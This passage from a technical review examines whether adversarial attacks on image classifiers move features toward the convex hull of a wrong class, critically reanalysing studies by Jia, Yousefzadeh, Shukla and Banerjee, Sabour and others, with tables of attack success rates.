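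In a weaker version, the features only need to come closer to the wrong hull than to the right one. Jia and colleagues also tested how well the nearest hull predicts the true class, leaving each training vector out of its own class's hull because its distance would otherwise be zero. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the nearest hull belonged to the correct class for 62.3 per cent of training images, while the network itself classified 94.7 per cent correctly. The nearest hull therefore did not determine the label in this network, since at least 32 per cent of the training images were closer to a wrong class's hull and still received the right label. The network had overfitted badly, and a better one might show closer agreement.

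On test data, nearest-hull classification was slightly more accurate than the network, at 49.4 per cent in the last hidden layer and 52.2 per cent in the first. Jia and colleagues report an improvement on every test set in all four layers, but their figures contain two exceptions, in the first two layers of one network for academic data. They see the good results as evidence that the activations have a simple geometric structure. However, nearest-hull classification is just as accurate on raw MNIST pixels (98.5 per cent, compared with 97.6 to 98.3 per cent in the hidden layers), so at least for MNIST, the images had this structure before the network processed them.

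### Checking whether two hulls overlap

Two hulls can overlap even if neither contains a training vector of the other class, as the diagonals of the square do in the earlier example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the hulls are disjoint. They add that checking whether they are disjoint has an "infeasible computational lower bound".

That remark is wrong for hulls of finitely many points. Two such hulls are disjoint exactly when a flat surface strictly separates the two sets of points. If the surface exists, every weighted average stays on its own side. If the hulls are disjoint, the surface halfway between their two closest points separates them. To look for it, one can solve another linear programme, which asks for a direction w and a constant c such that

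w · f(x) + c ≥ 1 for every training image x of class i

w · f(x) + c ≤ −1 for every training image x of class k

For two CIFAR-10 classes and 1,024 units, this is 10,000 inequalities in 1,025 unknowns. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so all four layers require 180 such programmes, a modest computation. A quadratic programme with one set of weights for each class would also give the distance between the hulls. Filippozzi and colleagues cite a published algorithm for separating two convex sets, and treat the membership test as the special case in which one set is a single point.

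Later in the same paper, Jia and colleagues discuss the volume of a hull and of the overlap between two hulls. These volumes are hard to compute in high dimensions, but checking whether two hulls overlap doesn't require them.

The MNIST network classified all its training images correctly, so the proof for linear last layers implies that its class hulls in the last hidden layer are disjoint. Whether the hulls are disjoint in the other three networks, or in the earlier layers of any of the four, will remain unknown until someone solves the programmes.

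### The training-set hull in a CIFAR-10 network

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) tested whether CIFAR-10 test images lie inside the convex hull of the training set, both in pixel space and in the feature space of a convolutional residual network. All 10,000 test images were outside the hull in pixel space, in the 4,096-dimensional layer before the last pooling step, and in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer.

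The distances in pixel space were moderate. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull, while two training images were 4,838 apart on average and 13,621 at most.

Yousefzadeh's 2022 study also measured distances to the decision boundaries in the 64-dimensional layer. The features of one test image, a cat, were 0.508 from the training-set hull and 2.546 from the nearest decision boundary, the one between cats and birds. The hull was nearer than the boundary for 78.3 per cent of all test images. In pixel space, he reports that the boundaries are very close to the images and the hull is farther away.

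The exceptions include a picture of a bird between parallel wires. Its features were 0.37 from the boundary but 2.14 from the hull. When Yousefzadeh removed the wires, the features moved by 5.21, to a point 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from the boundary. He concludes that images near a boundary and far from the hull are ambiguous to the model. This picture fits that conclusion, but one edited image can't show how general the pattern is.

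He then replaced every test image with its projection on the training-set hull. In pixel space this reduced the network's accuracy from above 90 per cent to 33 per cent. In feature space the accuracy did not change. Much of the second result follows from geometry. For 78.3 per cent of the images, the hull is nearer than the nearest boundary, so moving the image to its projection cannot change its label. Only the result for the remaining 21.7 per cent is a finding about the network, and even there a few labels could have changed from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right, leaving the accuracy the same.

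Each projection onto the hull is a weighted average of a few training images, which Yousefzadeh calls its support. In feature space, 78 per cent of the support images had the same class as the test image, compared with 27 per cent in pixel space. For the cat, the four support images with the largest weights were all cats in feature space, but only one of the top four was a cat in pixel space.

So the part of the training-set hull closest to a test image consists mostly of images of its own class. An attacker who wants the cat classified as a bird would move it toward the hull of the birds, which is much farther away than 0.508. By the convexity proof, the hull of all correctly classified birds lies beyond the boundary, so it is at least 2.546 from the cat. The same holds for every other wrong class. The training-set hull is usually nearer than the boundary, but the hull of a wrong class cannot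 be if the network classifies that class's training images correctly.

### Whether lying outside the hull means extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the convex hull of the training set to define extrapolation. It also noted that in high dimensions, new data fall outside the hull even when they come from the same source as the training data, because most of a high-dimensional shape's volume is near its surface.

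Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, turned this point into a general argument. They began with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points, the probability that a new point lies in their hull approaches zero as d grows. For d = 64, this threshold is about 67 million, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Image features are not uniformly distributed in a ball, so the theorem is only a guide.

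They therefore tested real images with ResNet-18, a standard network whose last hidden layer has 512 features. They kept 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen features and counted the test images inside the convex hull of the training set. An image outside the hull on 30 features is also outside it on all 512, because a weighted average of the training images' features that matches the image on all 512 would also match it on any 30. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for a network with random weights and for one trained on ImageNet.

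| Test images | Weights | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | trained | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | random | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | trained | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | random | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | trained | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks in use almost always extrapolate. They argue that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises, because these networks also perform very well. In the table, training made little difference to membership except on MNIST, so membership mainly reflects the number of features and images. This supports both Balestriero and colleagues' argument and the simpler explanation of what Jia and colleagues found.

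Yousefzadeh agrees that classification requires extrapolation but considers its extent informative. He distinguishes moderate extrapolation, where an image lies a fraction of the hull's diameter away, from cases such as giving a medical scan to a network for everyday objects. One objection is that high dimension alone puts test images outside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) answers that the CIFAR-10 network has only 64 features for 50,000 training images. This answer is weak, because hardly any CIFAR or ImageNet images in the table remain inside the hull even with only 30 features. The argument from distance is better, because images that are all outside the hull can still differ in how far they are from it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

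In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the hull is in the wrong space. Suppose inputs vary along a line and two units respond to different parts of it, each with a bell-shaped response. As the input moves along the line, the two activations trace a curve in feature space. The hull of two training points is the straight segment between them, so the curve between those points lies outside the hull, even though the inputs that produce it lie between the two training inputs.

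He trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with 128 units in the last hidden layer. He then trained autoencoders to compress that layer's activations to between 2 and 16 numbers. Codes of 8 numbers, and sometimes 4, were enough to rebuild the activations with almost no loss of classification accuracy. Almost all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training set when the codes had up to 8 numbers, and about half did when they had 16.

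Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many of the corners then appeared inside the hull of the rest. So a nonlinear compression can move points into a hull that they were outside in the original space. Unlike those methods, Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoders have to preserve the information the classifier uses, but this doesn't guarantee that they preserve hulls.

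His choice of space has another drawback for studying attacks. The map from compressed codes to class scores includes a nonlinear decoder, so the convexity proof does not cover hulls of codes.

Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with the other side that test images lie outside the hull in the full feature space and that membership isn't the right criterion. Using the 16-number codes, he found that distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than membership did, and that the effect of membership varied between networks. This could happen because, as Barbiero and colleagues had pointed out, a point just outside the hull may be close to many training points, while a point inside it may fall in a large gap between them.

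### Class hulls in larger networks

Most of these measurements concern the training-set hull, so they do not show how far the features of an ordinary image are from the hull of each wrong class, or whether those distances predict which errors an attack can cause. Jia and colleagues measured class hulls, but in fully connected networks, one of which classified CIFAR-10 poorly. Yousefzadeh measured distances to boundaries in a single network with 64 features, and another training run or architecture could give different distances. Computing the missing distances to class hulls for that network would take little compute, since Filippozzi and colleagues needed less than 10 minutes to estimate the distances from 10,000 images to ten class hulls in 784 dimensions.

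Balestriero and colleagues used far more data, about a million ImageNet training images, but tested only membership in the hull of the whole training set. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and many networks for it have 2,048 features. The hull of a class therefore has at most about 1,299 dimensions and no volume in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. Barbiero and colleagues show that a new point almost never falls in such a hull, whatever its class, so testing membership in the class hulls would reveal almost nothing. A point's distance to the hull still differs from class to class, so in networks of this size, only measuring distances could show whether an attack brings an image closer to the class it is mistaken for.

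## Experiments that shift latent codes toward another class and decode an image

Distances to a hull don't show what happens when an image moves toward it. Shukla and Banerjee made such moves by shifting the latent codes of an autoencoder, whose decoder turns a shifted code back into a picture. Their baseline method uses convex hulls to move the codes, while their proposed method trains a generator and a classifier together and never computes a hull. The success rates of around 90 per cent come from the generator, except for one that they call spurious.

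### The hull method

The autoencoder has an encoder h, based on the standard network ResNet-18, and a small decoder g. A fully connected layer f′ predicts the class from the code h(x). Training adjusts all three together to reduce

½ · L₁(g(h(x)), x) + ½ · L_ce(f′(h(x)), y)

L₁ is the pixel difference between the rebuilt image and the original. L_ce is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right class y. The encoder turns 64 × 64-pixel images into codes of 8 numbers for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. Because f′ classifies the code itself, this set-up could in principle test the hull account directly.

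Shukla and Banerjee carry out the attack in a plane. They use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the codes vary most, represent each code by its coordinates along them, and build the hull of each class from the resulting points. An untargeted attack moves an image's point toward the nearest face of its own class's hull and out of the hull, while a targeted attack moves the point toward the centroid of the target class. After each step, inverse PCA converts the two coordinates back into a code of 8 or 32 numbers, the decoder generates an image from the code, and the encoder and f′ classify that image. The attack stops when the label changes or after a fixed number of steps.

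On MNIST, the targeted attack succeeded for 32.06 per cent of test images and the untargeted attack for 49.40 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 15.64 and 91.60 per cent. Shukla and Banerjee attribute the 91.60 per cent rate to the poor quality of the decoded images. Their structural similarity to the originals was only about 0.01, on a scale where identical images score 1.

The rates for individual classes support this explanation. When the target was class 3 (cats, in the usual numbering of CIFAR-10), 97.5 per cent of the images were classified as the target. For six of the other targets, none were. In the untargeted attack, the label changed for only 41.2 per cent of cat images, compared with at least 83.9 per cent in every other class. Both patterns would appear if the classifier labelled most of the ruined images as cats, whatever the direction of the shift.

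On MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded for more than 87 per cent of images of the digits 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6, but for less than 11 per cent of images of each of the other five digits. This may be because the attack moves an image's latent code out of its class's hull by the shortest path, regardless of where the other classes are. A class's decision region usually extends beyond its hull, so if no other class lies in that direction, the code can keep moving without crossing a decision boundary.

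Some of the printed figures disagree. For the targeted attack on MNIST, the accuracy on the shifted images is 9.76 per cent in the text but 67.94 per cent in the table. The printed average success rate, 32.06 per cent, is the same as the rate listed for the digit 9, but the ten listed rates average 39.4 per cent. For the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, the printed average accuracy is 0.83, but the listed accuracies average 8.4 per cent. The hull method does not look strong after any of these corrections.

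### What PCA removes before the shift

Let z be an image's code, m the mean code, P the matrix whose two columns are the directions that PCA keeps, and s the shift within the plane. The decoder then receives

z′ = m + P(Pᵀ(z − m) + s)

With no shift, this is m + PPᵀ(z − m), which equals z only if z lies in the plane. For any other code, the round trip deletes whatever lies outside the plane, removing six of the eight dimensions for MNIST and 30 of the 32 for CIFAR-10. The decoded image and its label can therefore change even if the attack never moves the point.

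The obvious control is to run the procedure with s = 0 and count the label changes. Shukla and Banerjee report no such control, so we can't tell from their success rates how much of the effect comes from the shift and how much from the projection. They could also have avoided most of the problem by decoding z + Ps, which applies the same shift but keeps the rest of the code.

They reduced the codes to two dimensions because they thought constructing a hull in more dimensions was computationally infeasible. But the targeted attack needs only a centroid, and averaging 5,000 codes of 32 numbers takes almost no time. An untargeted attack could aim for the closest point in the nearest hull of another class, which the quadratic programme for distances finds directly.

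Even if f′ is a single linear layer, so that the convexity proof covers the codes, the attack is tested on the decoded image, which the encoder turns into a new code that may differ from the shifted one. A failed attack could mean that the shift never crossed a boundary, or that it did and the decoder lost the change. We can't tell which happened without the labels of the shifted codes. The low success rates are therefore also weak evidence against the hull account.

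### The generator method

In an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Shukla and Banerjee use an encoder and decoder as the generator G, which takes an image x and returns an altered version G(x). Their discriminator D is a ResNet-18 that returns class scores, so it is also the classifier under attack. For a target class τ, the two networks reduce these losses:

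L_D = ½ · L_ce(D(x), y) + ½ · L_ce(D(G(x)), τ)

L_G = 0.1 · L_ce(D(G(x)), τ) + 0.9 · L₁(x, G(x))

The first term of L_D trains the classifier to label real images correctly, and the second trains it to label generated images as τ. The first term of L_G trains the generator to produce images that the classifier labels τ, and the second keeps them close to the originals. Neither loss uses a hull, a centroid or a distance between codes.

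For untargeted attacks, τ becomes c* − y, where c* is the highest class number. With classes numbered from 0 to 9, the networks learn to turn 0s into 9s and 3s into 6s. Each class has one fixed wrong label during training, but any wrong label counts as a success when the attacks are scored.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and the attack success rate, both in per cent. For CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, which have 100 and 120 classes, the figures are averages over ten randomly chosen targets.

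| Images | Attack | Accuracy on originals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | targeted | 88.80 | 92.86 |
| MNIST | untargeted | 86.18 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | targeted | 71.70 | 85.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 80.20 | 87.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | targeted | 89.83 | 93.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | targeted | 54.28 | 93.78 |
| Stanford Dogs | targeted | 20.29 | 98.94 |

It is unclear what the targeted success rates measure. For every MNIST and CIFAR-10 target, the success rate and the accuracy on generated images add up to exactly 100 per cent. This would rarely happen in a real targeted attack, since some images would end up in a third class, so one column is probably 100 minus the other. If the accuracies were measured, the "targeted" rates include every kind of error. But the accuracies of 10.5 and 10.01 per cent given in the text suggest that the rates include only images classified as the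 target, because an attack that sends nearly all images to one of ten classes would leave an accuracy of about 10 per cent.

### A classifier trained to give the wrong label

Here the classifier learns to give generated images the wrong label, and the generator learns to produce images that the classifier mislabels. An attack normally has to fool a classifier that someone else has already trained. L_D and L_G contain the same term, so the two networks share an objective on this point, whereas the networks in an ordinary GAN have opposing objectives.

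Suppose the generator copies each image and makes one corner pixel slightly brighter, so the pixel loss is almost zero. The classifier can learn to predict τ whenever that pixel is bright and to classify normally otherwise, so its loss is also close to zero. The attack success rate would be 100 per cent, but training a classifier without the generator would not teach it to associate that pixel with τ. It is unknown whether Shukla and Banerjee's networks learned such a signal, but the losses do not prevent it.

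The low accuracy on unaltered images may be a side effect of this training. If the generator copied every image perfectly, each picture would appear in training under two different labels, and the classifier could not fit both. It has to rely on some difference between real and generated images, and it mislabels any real image that it mistakes for a generated one. In the hull method, the classifier learned only from correct labels and reached 93.66 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.70 and 80.20 per cent here. The errors on original images also inflate the untargeted success rate, since an attack that changed nothing would score 19.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. On Stanford Dogs, the classifier mislabelled four out of five original images, and Shukla and Banerjee suspect that this explains the very high success rate.

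A fair test would train the classifier on real images only, freeze it, and then train the generator. A simpler test would run a separate classifier, such as the one from the hull method, on the generated images. Shukla and Banerjee report neither test, and their activation maps and two-dimensional feature plots also come from the jointly trained classifier. The success rates therefore show that a generator and a classifier can be trained together so that the classifier mislabels the generator's images, but not that an independently trained classifier is vulnerable.

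### The comparison with pixel attacks

Shukla and Banerjee also ran FGSM and PGD, each with two limits on the change per pixel. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The generator's figures are for the untargeted version.

| Images | Cap | FGSM | PGD | Generator (no cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 17.6 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
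| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 56.5 | 5.7 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 50.8 | 0.1 | 12.4 |

PGD beat the generator at both caps on CIFAR-10 and at the larger cap on MNIST. The generator beat FGSM throughout. Shukla and Banerjee describe their method as comparable to PGD, which is a fair summary of the results, though they don't state which classifier FGSM and PGD attacked. The generator also had an advantage because its classifier was being trained in a way that helped it. So the paper does not show that shifts in latent space succeed where gradient-based pixel attacks fail.

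The pixel term in L_G replaces ε with a soft limit and has nine times the weight of the attack term. The resulting changes are similar in size to those of the pixel attacks. On MNIST, Shukla and Banerjee report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.7 decibels for untargeted attacks and 17.1 for targeted ones, which correspond to typical changes per pixel of about 8 and 14 per cent of the full brightness range. The caps for the pixel attacks are 10 and 20 per cent.

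They also report an average "L₂ norm" of 0.079 for MNIST and 0.016 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is consistent with the signal-to-noise ratio only if it is an average per pixel rather than the length of the whole change. If the CIFAR-10 figure is also an average per pixel, it lies between the two caps for PGD.

Structural similarity on MNIST was 0.85 for untargeted attacks and 0.78 for targeted ones, so the digits kept most of their shape. Shukla and Banerjee don't report these scores for the generator on the other datasets, or any test of whether people still saw the original class.

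### Mixing in the codes of another class

An earlier attack avoids the problem of the cooperating classifier because it targets separate networks. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) used a variational autoencoder, whose codes follow a simple probability distribution so that nearby codes also decode to plausible images. They computed the mean and spread of the codes for each class. A helper classifier identified the second most likely class for an image, and a small network learned how to mix a code typical of that class into the image's own code. The decoder then turned the mixed code into an image. The classifiers under attack had been adversarially trained, meaning that their training included attacked images.

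This method is closer to the hull account than the generator method is, because the mean code of a class always lies in the hull of its codes. But the mixture's weights don't have to sum to 1. A typical setting gave the image's own code a weight of 0.6 and the other class's code a weight of 0.8, so the mixture may not lie between them.

The attack succeeded for about 50 per cent of images on MNIST, 80 per cent on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 46 per cent on CelebA (faces classified by gender). Upadhyay and Mukherjee list PGD success rates of 10.4, 20.5 and 59.9 per cent, taken from the best public results. They say the figures aren't comparable, because a larger PGD budget makes the noise visible, whereas a larger shift of the code produces a different but still realistic image.

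That difference also makes the success rates hard to interpret. If the realistic new image shows another digit, the new label is right and the attack has failed. On MNIST, the classifier kept about 70 per cent accuracy when the image's own code had a weight of 0.6. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent only when that weight was zero. At zero, the original image can influence the result only through the small network that adjusts the other class's code and the losses that keep the output similar to the original. Upadhyay and Mukherjee show examples labelled by people, but don't report how often people still recognised the original class. Adversarial training also protects a classifier only against small pixel changes, and this attack sets no hard limit on the size of those changes.

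### Latent searches against fixed classifiers

Two studies from 2026 search latent codes while both the classifier and the network that draws the images stay fixed.

Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, used a generator that takes a class and a latent code as input. They fixed the class and searched for codes whose images the classifier assigned to a chosen second class. Their search method, ATLAS, uses only the classifier's output and chooses each new round of codes based on the scores so far. It could test up to 650 codes for each of 20 pairs of classes, and a pair counted as a success if at least one code worked.

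They also drew codes uniformly at random, which provides a baseline that Shukla and Banerjee's experiments lack:

| Classifier | ATLAS: pairs with a success | Random: pairs with a success | ATLAS: successful codes per pair | Random: successful codes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 95% | 26% | 174.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 100% | 85% | 203.4 | 10.9 |
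| ImageNet, adversarial training | 100% | 55% | 115.1 | 15.3 |

A guided search finds far more errors than random codes do, but random codes find more than random pixel noise usually does. One likely reason is that each random code produces a new picture, whereas noise slightly changes an existing one. A classifier that errs on a few per cent of new pictures will probably err on some of 650, and these can be ordinary mistakes. The generator may also draw the requested class badly, and the success rate doesn't account for this because it depends only on the classifier's answer. Gibson and colleagues looked at images of stingrays that a classifier took for great white sharks and found open ocean in every one, rather than the physical features of a shark.

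Testing the hull account requires comparing a shift toward a wrong class's hull with a random shift of the same length, and none of the four studies did this. The random draws can't serve as the control because they don't shift the code of a given image.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start from a given image and see only the classifier's labels. They solve the problem of decoder damage with a subtraction. If x is the original image, z its code and z′ the shifted code, the altered image is

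x + g(z′) − g(z)

Errors that the decoder makes in both decoded images cancel out, and with no shift the result is exactly x. When they removed this step and used g(z′) directly, the images became blurred and lost colour and fine detail. Decoding alone can therefore visibly change an image, as it may have done in Shukla and Banerjee's hull method.

The tests used standard pretrained networks, with 200 images per network for untargeted attacks and 200 pairs for targeted ones, and compared the latent attack with pixel attacks that also use only the network's output labels. After 10,000 queries to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the average length of the untargeted change was 3.10 for the latent attack and 1.71 for the best pixel attack. Spread over the 150,528 values of an image, these are typical changes of 0.8 and 0.4 per cent of the brightness range. On ResNet-50 the latent attack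 made the smaller change, 2.38 against 4.66. The latent attack also did better on measures of visual similarity, but on the transformer the gap was small (0.996 against 0.993 for structural similarity).

In targeted attacks, the latent method needed smaller changes than the competing attacks on every network. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khine and colleagues claim a sixfold reduction, from 77.9 to 12.8, but the 77.9 comes from a pixel attack that did badly on this task. The best pixel attack needed a change of 21.6, so the reduction from that is about 1.7-fold. The competing attacks don't use gradients, so the results don't show how the latent method would compare with PGD or DeepFool.

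The targeted version starts on the straight line from the image's code to the code of an example of the target class, and finds the point where the label changes. It then leaves that line and follows the decision boundary toward smaller changes, using an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. On ResNet-50, the average change fell from 65.9 after 1,000 queries to 12.8 after 10,000. Moving straight toward an example of the target class can therefore produce the wrong label, but the shift is much larger than necessary.

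## Experiments that change an image until a fixed classifier's features match another class

Feature matching changes only the image's pixels and leaves a trained classifier unchanged. This avoids two problems with shifting codes. The codes reach a classifier only through a decoder, and in Shukla and Banerjee's main experiments the classifier itself learned to give the wrong label.

### Matching the features of a single image

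Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from two photographs. The source is the picture that the altered image should still resemble, and the guide is a picture from another class. They search for the image I that solves

minimise ‖f(I) − f(guide)‖² subject to |I − source| ≤ δ for every pixel value

The function f gives the activations of the chosen layer. The most any pixel value can change is δ, usually 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or just under 4 per cent of the brightness range. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the method needs a target image and a layer, but no target label.

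Most of the tests used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. For 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's label. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Sabour and colleagues inspected the altered photographs themselves and found no visible trace of the guide, but they did not test this with other viewers.

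The table gives the average distance between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a percentage of the distance between source and guide. The last two columns are for untrained copies of CaffeNet with random weights. One copy's weights were also orthogonal.

| δ (of 255) | Second convolutional layer, trained | Last hidden layer, trained | Last hidden layer, orthogonal random weights | Last hidden layer, ordinary random weights |
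|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| 10 | 66 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| 15 | 57 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 25 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Changing each pixel value by at most 10 therefore closes 88 per cent of the distance, in the last hidden layer, between an image's features and those of an unrelated photograph, the guide. The classifier uses only these features, so it must give the image the guide's label once they are closer to the guide's features than those are to their nearest decision boundary. The new label is therefore expected, but it is surprising that such a small change to the pixels is enough.

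These figures also limit how far the altered image can be from the hull of the guide's class. Most of the guides were training images, so their features lie in that hull, and the distance to a hull can't exceed the distance to a point in it. With δ = 10, the altered image's distance from the hull is therefore at most 12 per cent of the distance between source and guide, on average. The altered image also moves well away from its own class. Only 8 per cent of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

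The altered image's features are also typical of those near the guide's. For 71 per cent of pairs in CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest training images in feature space. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to some of the guide's close neighbours, and it described the altered image about as well as other nearby images.

This is the clearest evidence that a nearly invisible change can bring features close to a wrong class's hull in a network that had no part in the attack. But the attack's objective was to move the features there. When Sabour and colleagues ran the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which is designed only to produce a wrong label, the altered features were not close to even their nearest neighbour in the new class, and a Gaussian around that neighbour described them poorly. So attacks aimed only at a wrong label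 generally don't move features into the region around the wrong class.

Feature matching also depends on the network's nonlinearity. Sabour and colleagues solved the same problem using a linear approximation of the network around the source image, and at least 80 per cent of the distance to the guide remained. Matches were far closer with the real network, so a linear estimate at the source image can greatly understate how far a small pixel change can move the features.

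### Untrained networks and small images

The results for random weights weaken the link between feature matching and classes. An untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, so their hulls have no special role in its feature space. Yet with orthogonal random weights, the altered image's features came as close to the guide image's features as they did in the trained network. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself may make these matches possible. Feature matching therefore shows that an attacker can match the features of almost any photograph, including one from a wrong class.

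The number of dimensions may partly explain why some layers are easier to match than others. CaffeNet takes 154,587 pixel values and has 4,096 features in its last hidden layer, so many images could produce nearly the same features. Its second convolutional layer has 186,624 activations, more than the image has values, and the match there was poor. But the number of dimensions doesn't explain every difference, since a normalisation layer with 43,264 activations was harder to match than a later convolutional layer with 64,896.

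On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method worked for some images in LeNet, a small early network, but others needed such a large δ that traces of the guide became visible. One likely reason is that small images have fewer values to change. With the same limit on the change to each value, a CaffeNet photograph can move about seven times as far in Euclidean distance as a CIFAR-10 image. These failures matter for the hull account because the published measurements of class hulls come mainly from networks for small inputs, while the easy matches come from ImageNet networks.

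Sabour and colleagues also often failed to match the last hidden layer of a CaffeNet that had received further training to recognise photographic styles, although they could easily match its class scores. They suspect that the extra training distorted the features, so that Euclidean distance no longer measured similarity well.

### The average of a class as the target

A single guide gives only one point in a class hull. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) allow the target t to be any vector, whether or not an image produces it. Their method computes the gradient of ½‖t − f(x)‖² with respect to the pixels and takes small steps to reduce this distance until the features are close enough to t or the network gives the desired label. The method doesn't cap the pixel change, but it stops after at most 500 steps.

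They tested it on VGG Face, a network that recognises 2,622 people. The target for each person was the average of that person's features over up to 50 test images, which lies in the convex hull of those features. They started from twelve photographs of celebrities, six of whom were not among the 2,622, and tried to make the network recognise each photograph as every other person in the collection in turn.

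The network accepted the false identity in 98.3 per cent of attempts. The altered photographs scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on average for structural similarity, after an alignment step that removes small shifts and rotations. For each starting photograph, the attack failed for only about 45 target people, and they were largely the same people each time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that these people were hard for the network to recognise in the first place.

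They compared this with an attack on the softmax output, which reached 98.4 per cent. Aiming at the class average gave slightly better visual similarity for ten of the twelve starting photographs. They mention only one exception in the text, but their figures contain two. The differences were at most about 0.01, and the softmax attack is a weak baseline because a saturated softmax gives small gradients.

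Face recognition systems often discard the last layer and accept a photograph if its features are within a threshold distance of a person's average. The region that belongs to a person is then a ball around that average, which lies in the convex hull, so moving the features close enough to the average fools the system. Against such systems, the attack succeeded every time, and with less visible changes. This comparison depends on the threshold, which Rozsa and colleagues set so that one impostor in a thousand would pass without any attack. A stricter threshold would require larger changes.

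An ordinary classifier has no such ball. This experiment also took its features from before the final ReLU, so the convexity proof does not guarantee that the network assigns a person's average features to that person. The high success rate shows that the average was a good target in practice, but not that it was better than other targets.

Because t can be chosen freely, the method could also provide the control missing from the latent-code studies, by setting t first to the closest point of a wrong class's hull and then to a random point at the same distance. Rozsa and colleagues used only class averages and, for the softmax attack, class outputs as targets.

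### Images recovered from points in feature space

Yousefzadeh set a stricter condition for the same problem. He fixed a point in the 64-dimensional feature space of his CIFAR-10 network and searched for the image closest to a chosen reference picture among images with exactly those features.

This search produced the image mentioned earlier, which looked very different from the cat even though its features were at the nearest boundary point, only 2.546 from the cat's. The image for the cat's projection onto the training-set hull, a much shorter move, looked more like the original. Pixel attacks need only tiny changes, so they evidently cross the boundary at another point, which is farther away in feature space but takes smaller pixel changes to reach.

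The distances between ordinary pictures help explain this. The features of 437 training images and 69 test images were closer to the cat's than the nearest boundary, which was 2.546 away. A move of that size is therefore larger than the difference between the cat and hundreds of other photographs, and there is no reason to expect it to be invisible. When Yousefzadeh searched for images whose features were exactly 2.546 from the cat's, the pictures he found varied greatly with the reference picture.

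When the cat image was blended step by step into another training image along a straight line in pixel space, its features followed a strongly curved path. An attack that moves in one direction in pixel space may therefore change direction in feature space, and its route is weak evidence of which convex hull it was approaching.

Differences between the two searches may explain why Yousefzadeh's result seems to conflict with the nearly invisible changes that produced matches in CaffeNet. Yousefzadeh required an exact match, while Sabour and colleagues accepted an approximate one, and his network takes much smaller images. His search problem is also not convex, so his algorithm may have missed an image with the same features that is closer to the original.

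### Where ordinary attacks leave the features

Yousefzadeh also measured how a standard attack changes an image's features. Before the attack, the second test image of CIFAR-10 was 2.494 from the nearest decision boundary and 0.845 from the training-set hull. After the attack, the network classified the image as an airplane, and it was 0.0001 from the boundary and 0.640 from the hull.

The attack moved the features almost exactly to the boundary. A point's distance to a boundary can't shrink by more than the point moves, so the features moved by at least 2.49. Their distance to the training-set hull shrank by only 0.205, about 8 per cent of that minimum.

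The training-set hull contains every class hull, so the attacked picture's features are at least 0.640 from the airplane hull, yet the classifier labels the picture "airplane". This example refutes the claim that an attack must move features into the hull of the wrong class. The weaker claim, that an attack moves them closer to that hull, remains open. Before the attack, the features were at least 2.494 from the hull of the correctly classified airplanes. They may have been much closer afterwards, but Yousefzadeh didn't measure that distance.

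He reports that attacks such as DeepFool generally move test images toward the training-set hull, which he finds unsurprising because the attacks use a model that learned from the training set. A simpler explanation is that the hull contains the space between the classes, and an attack moves an image from one class toward another.

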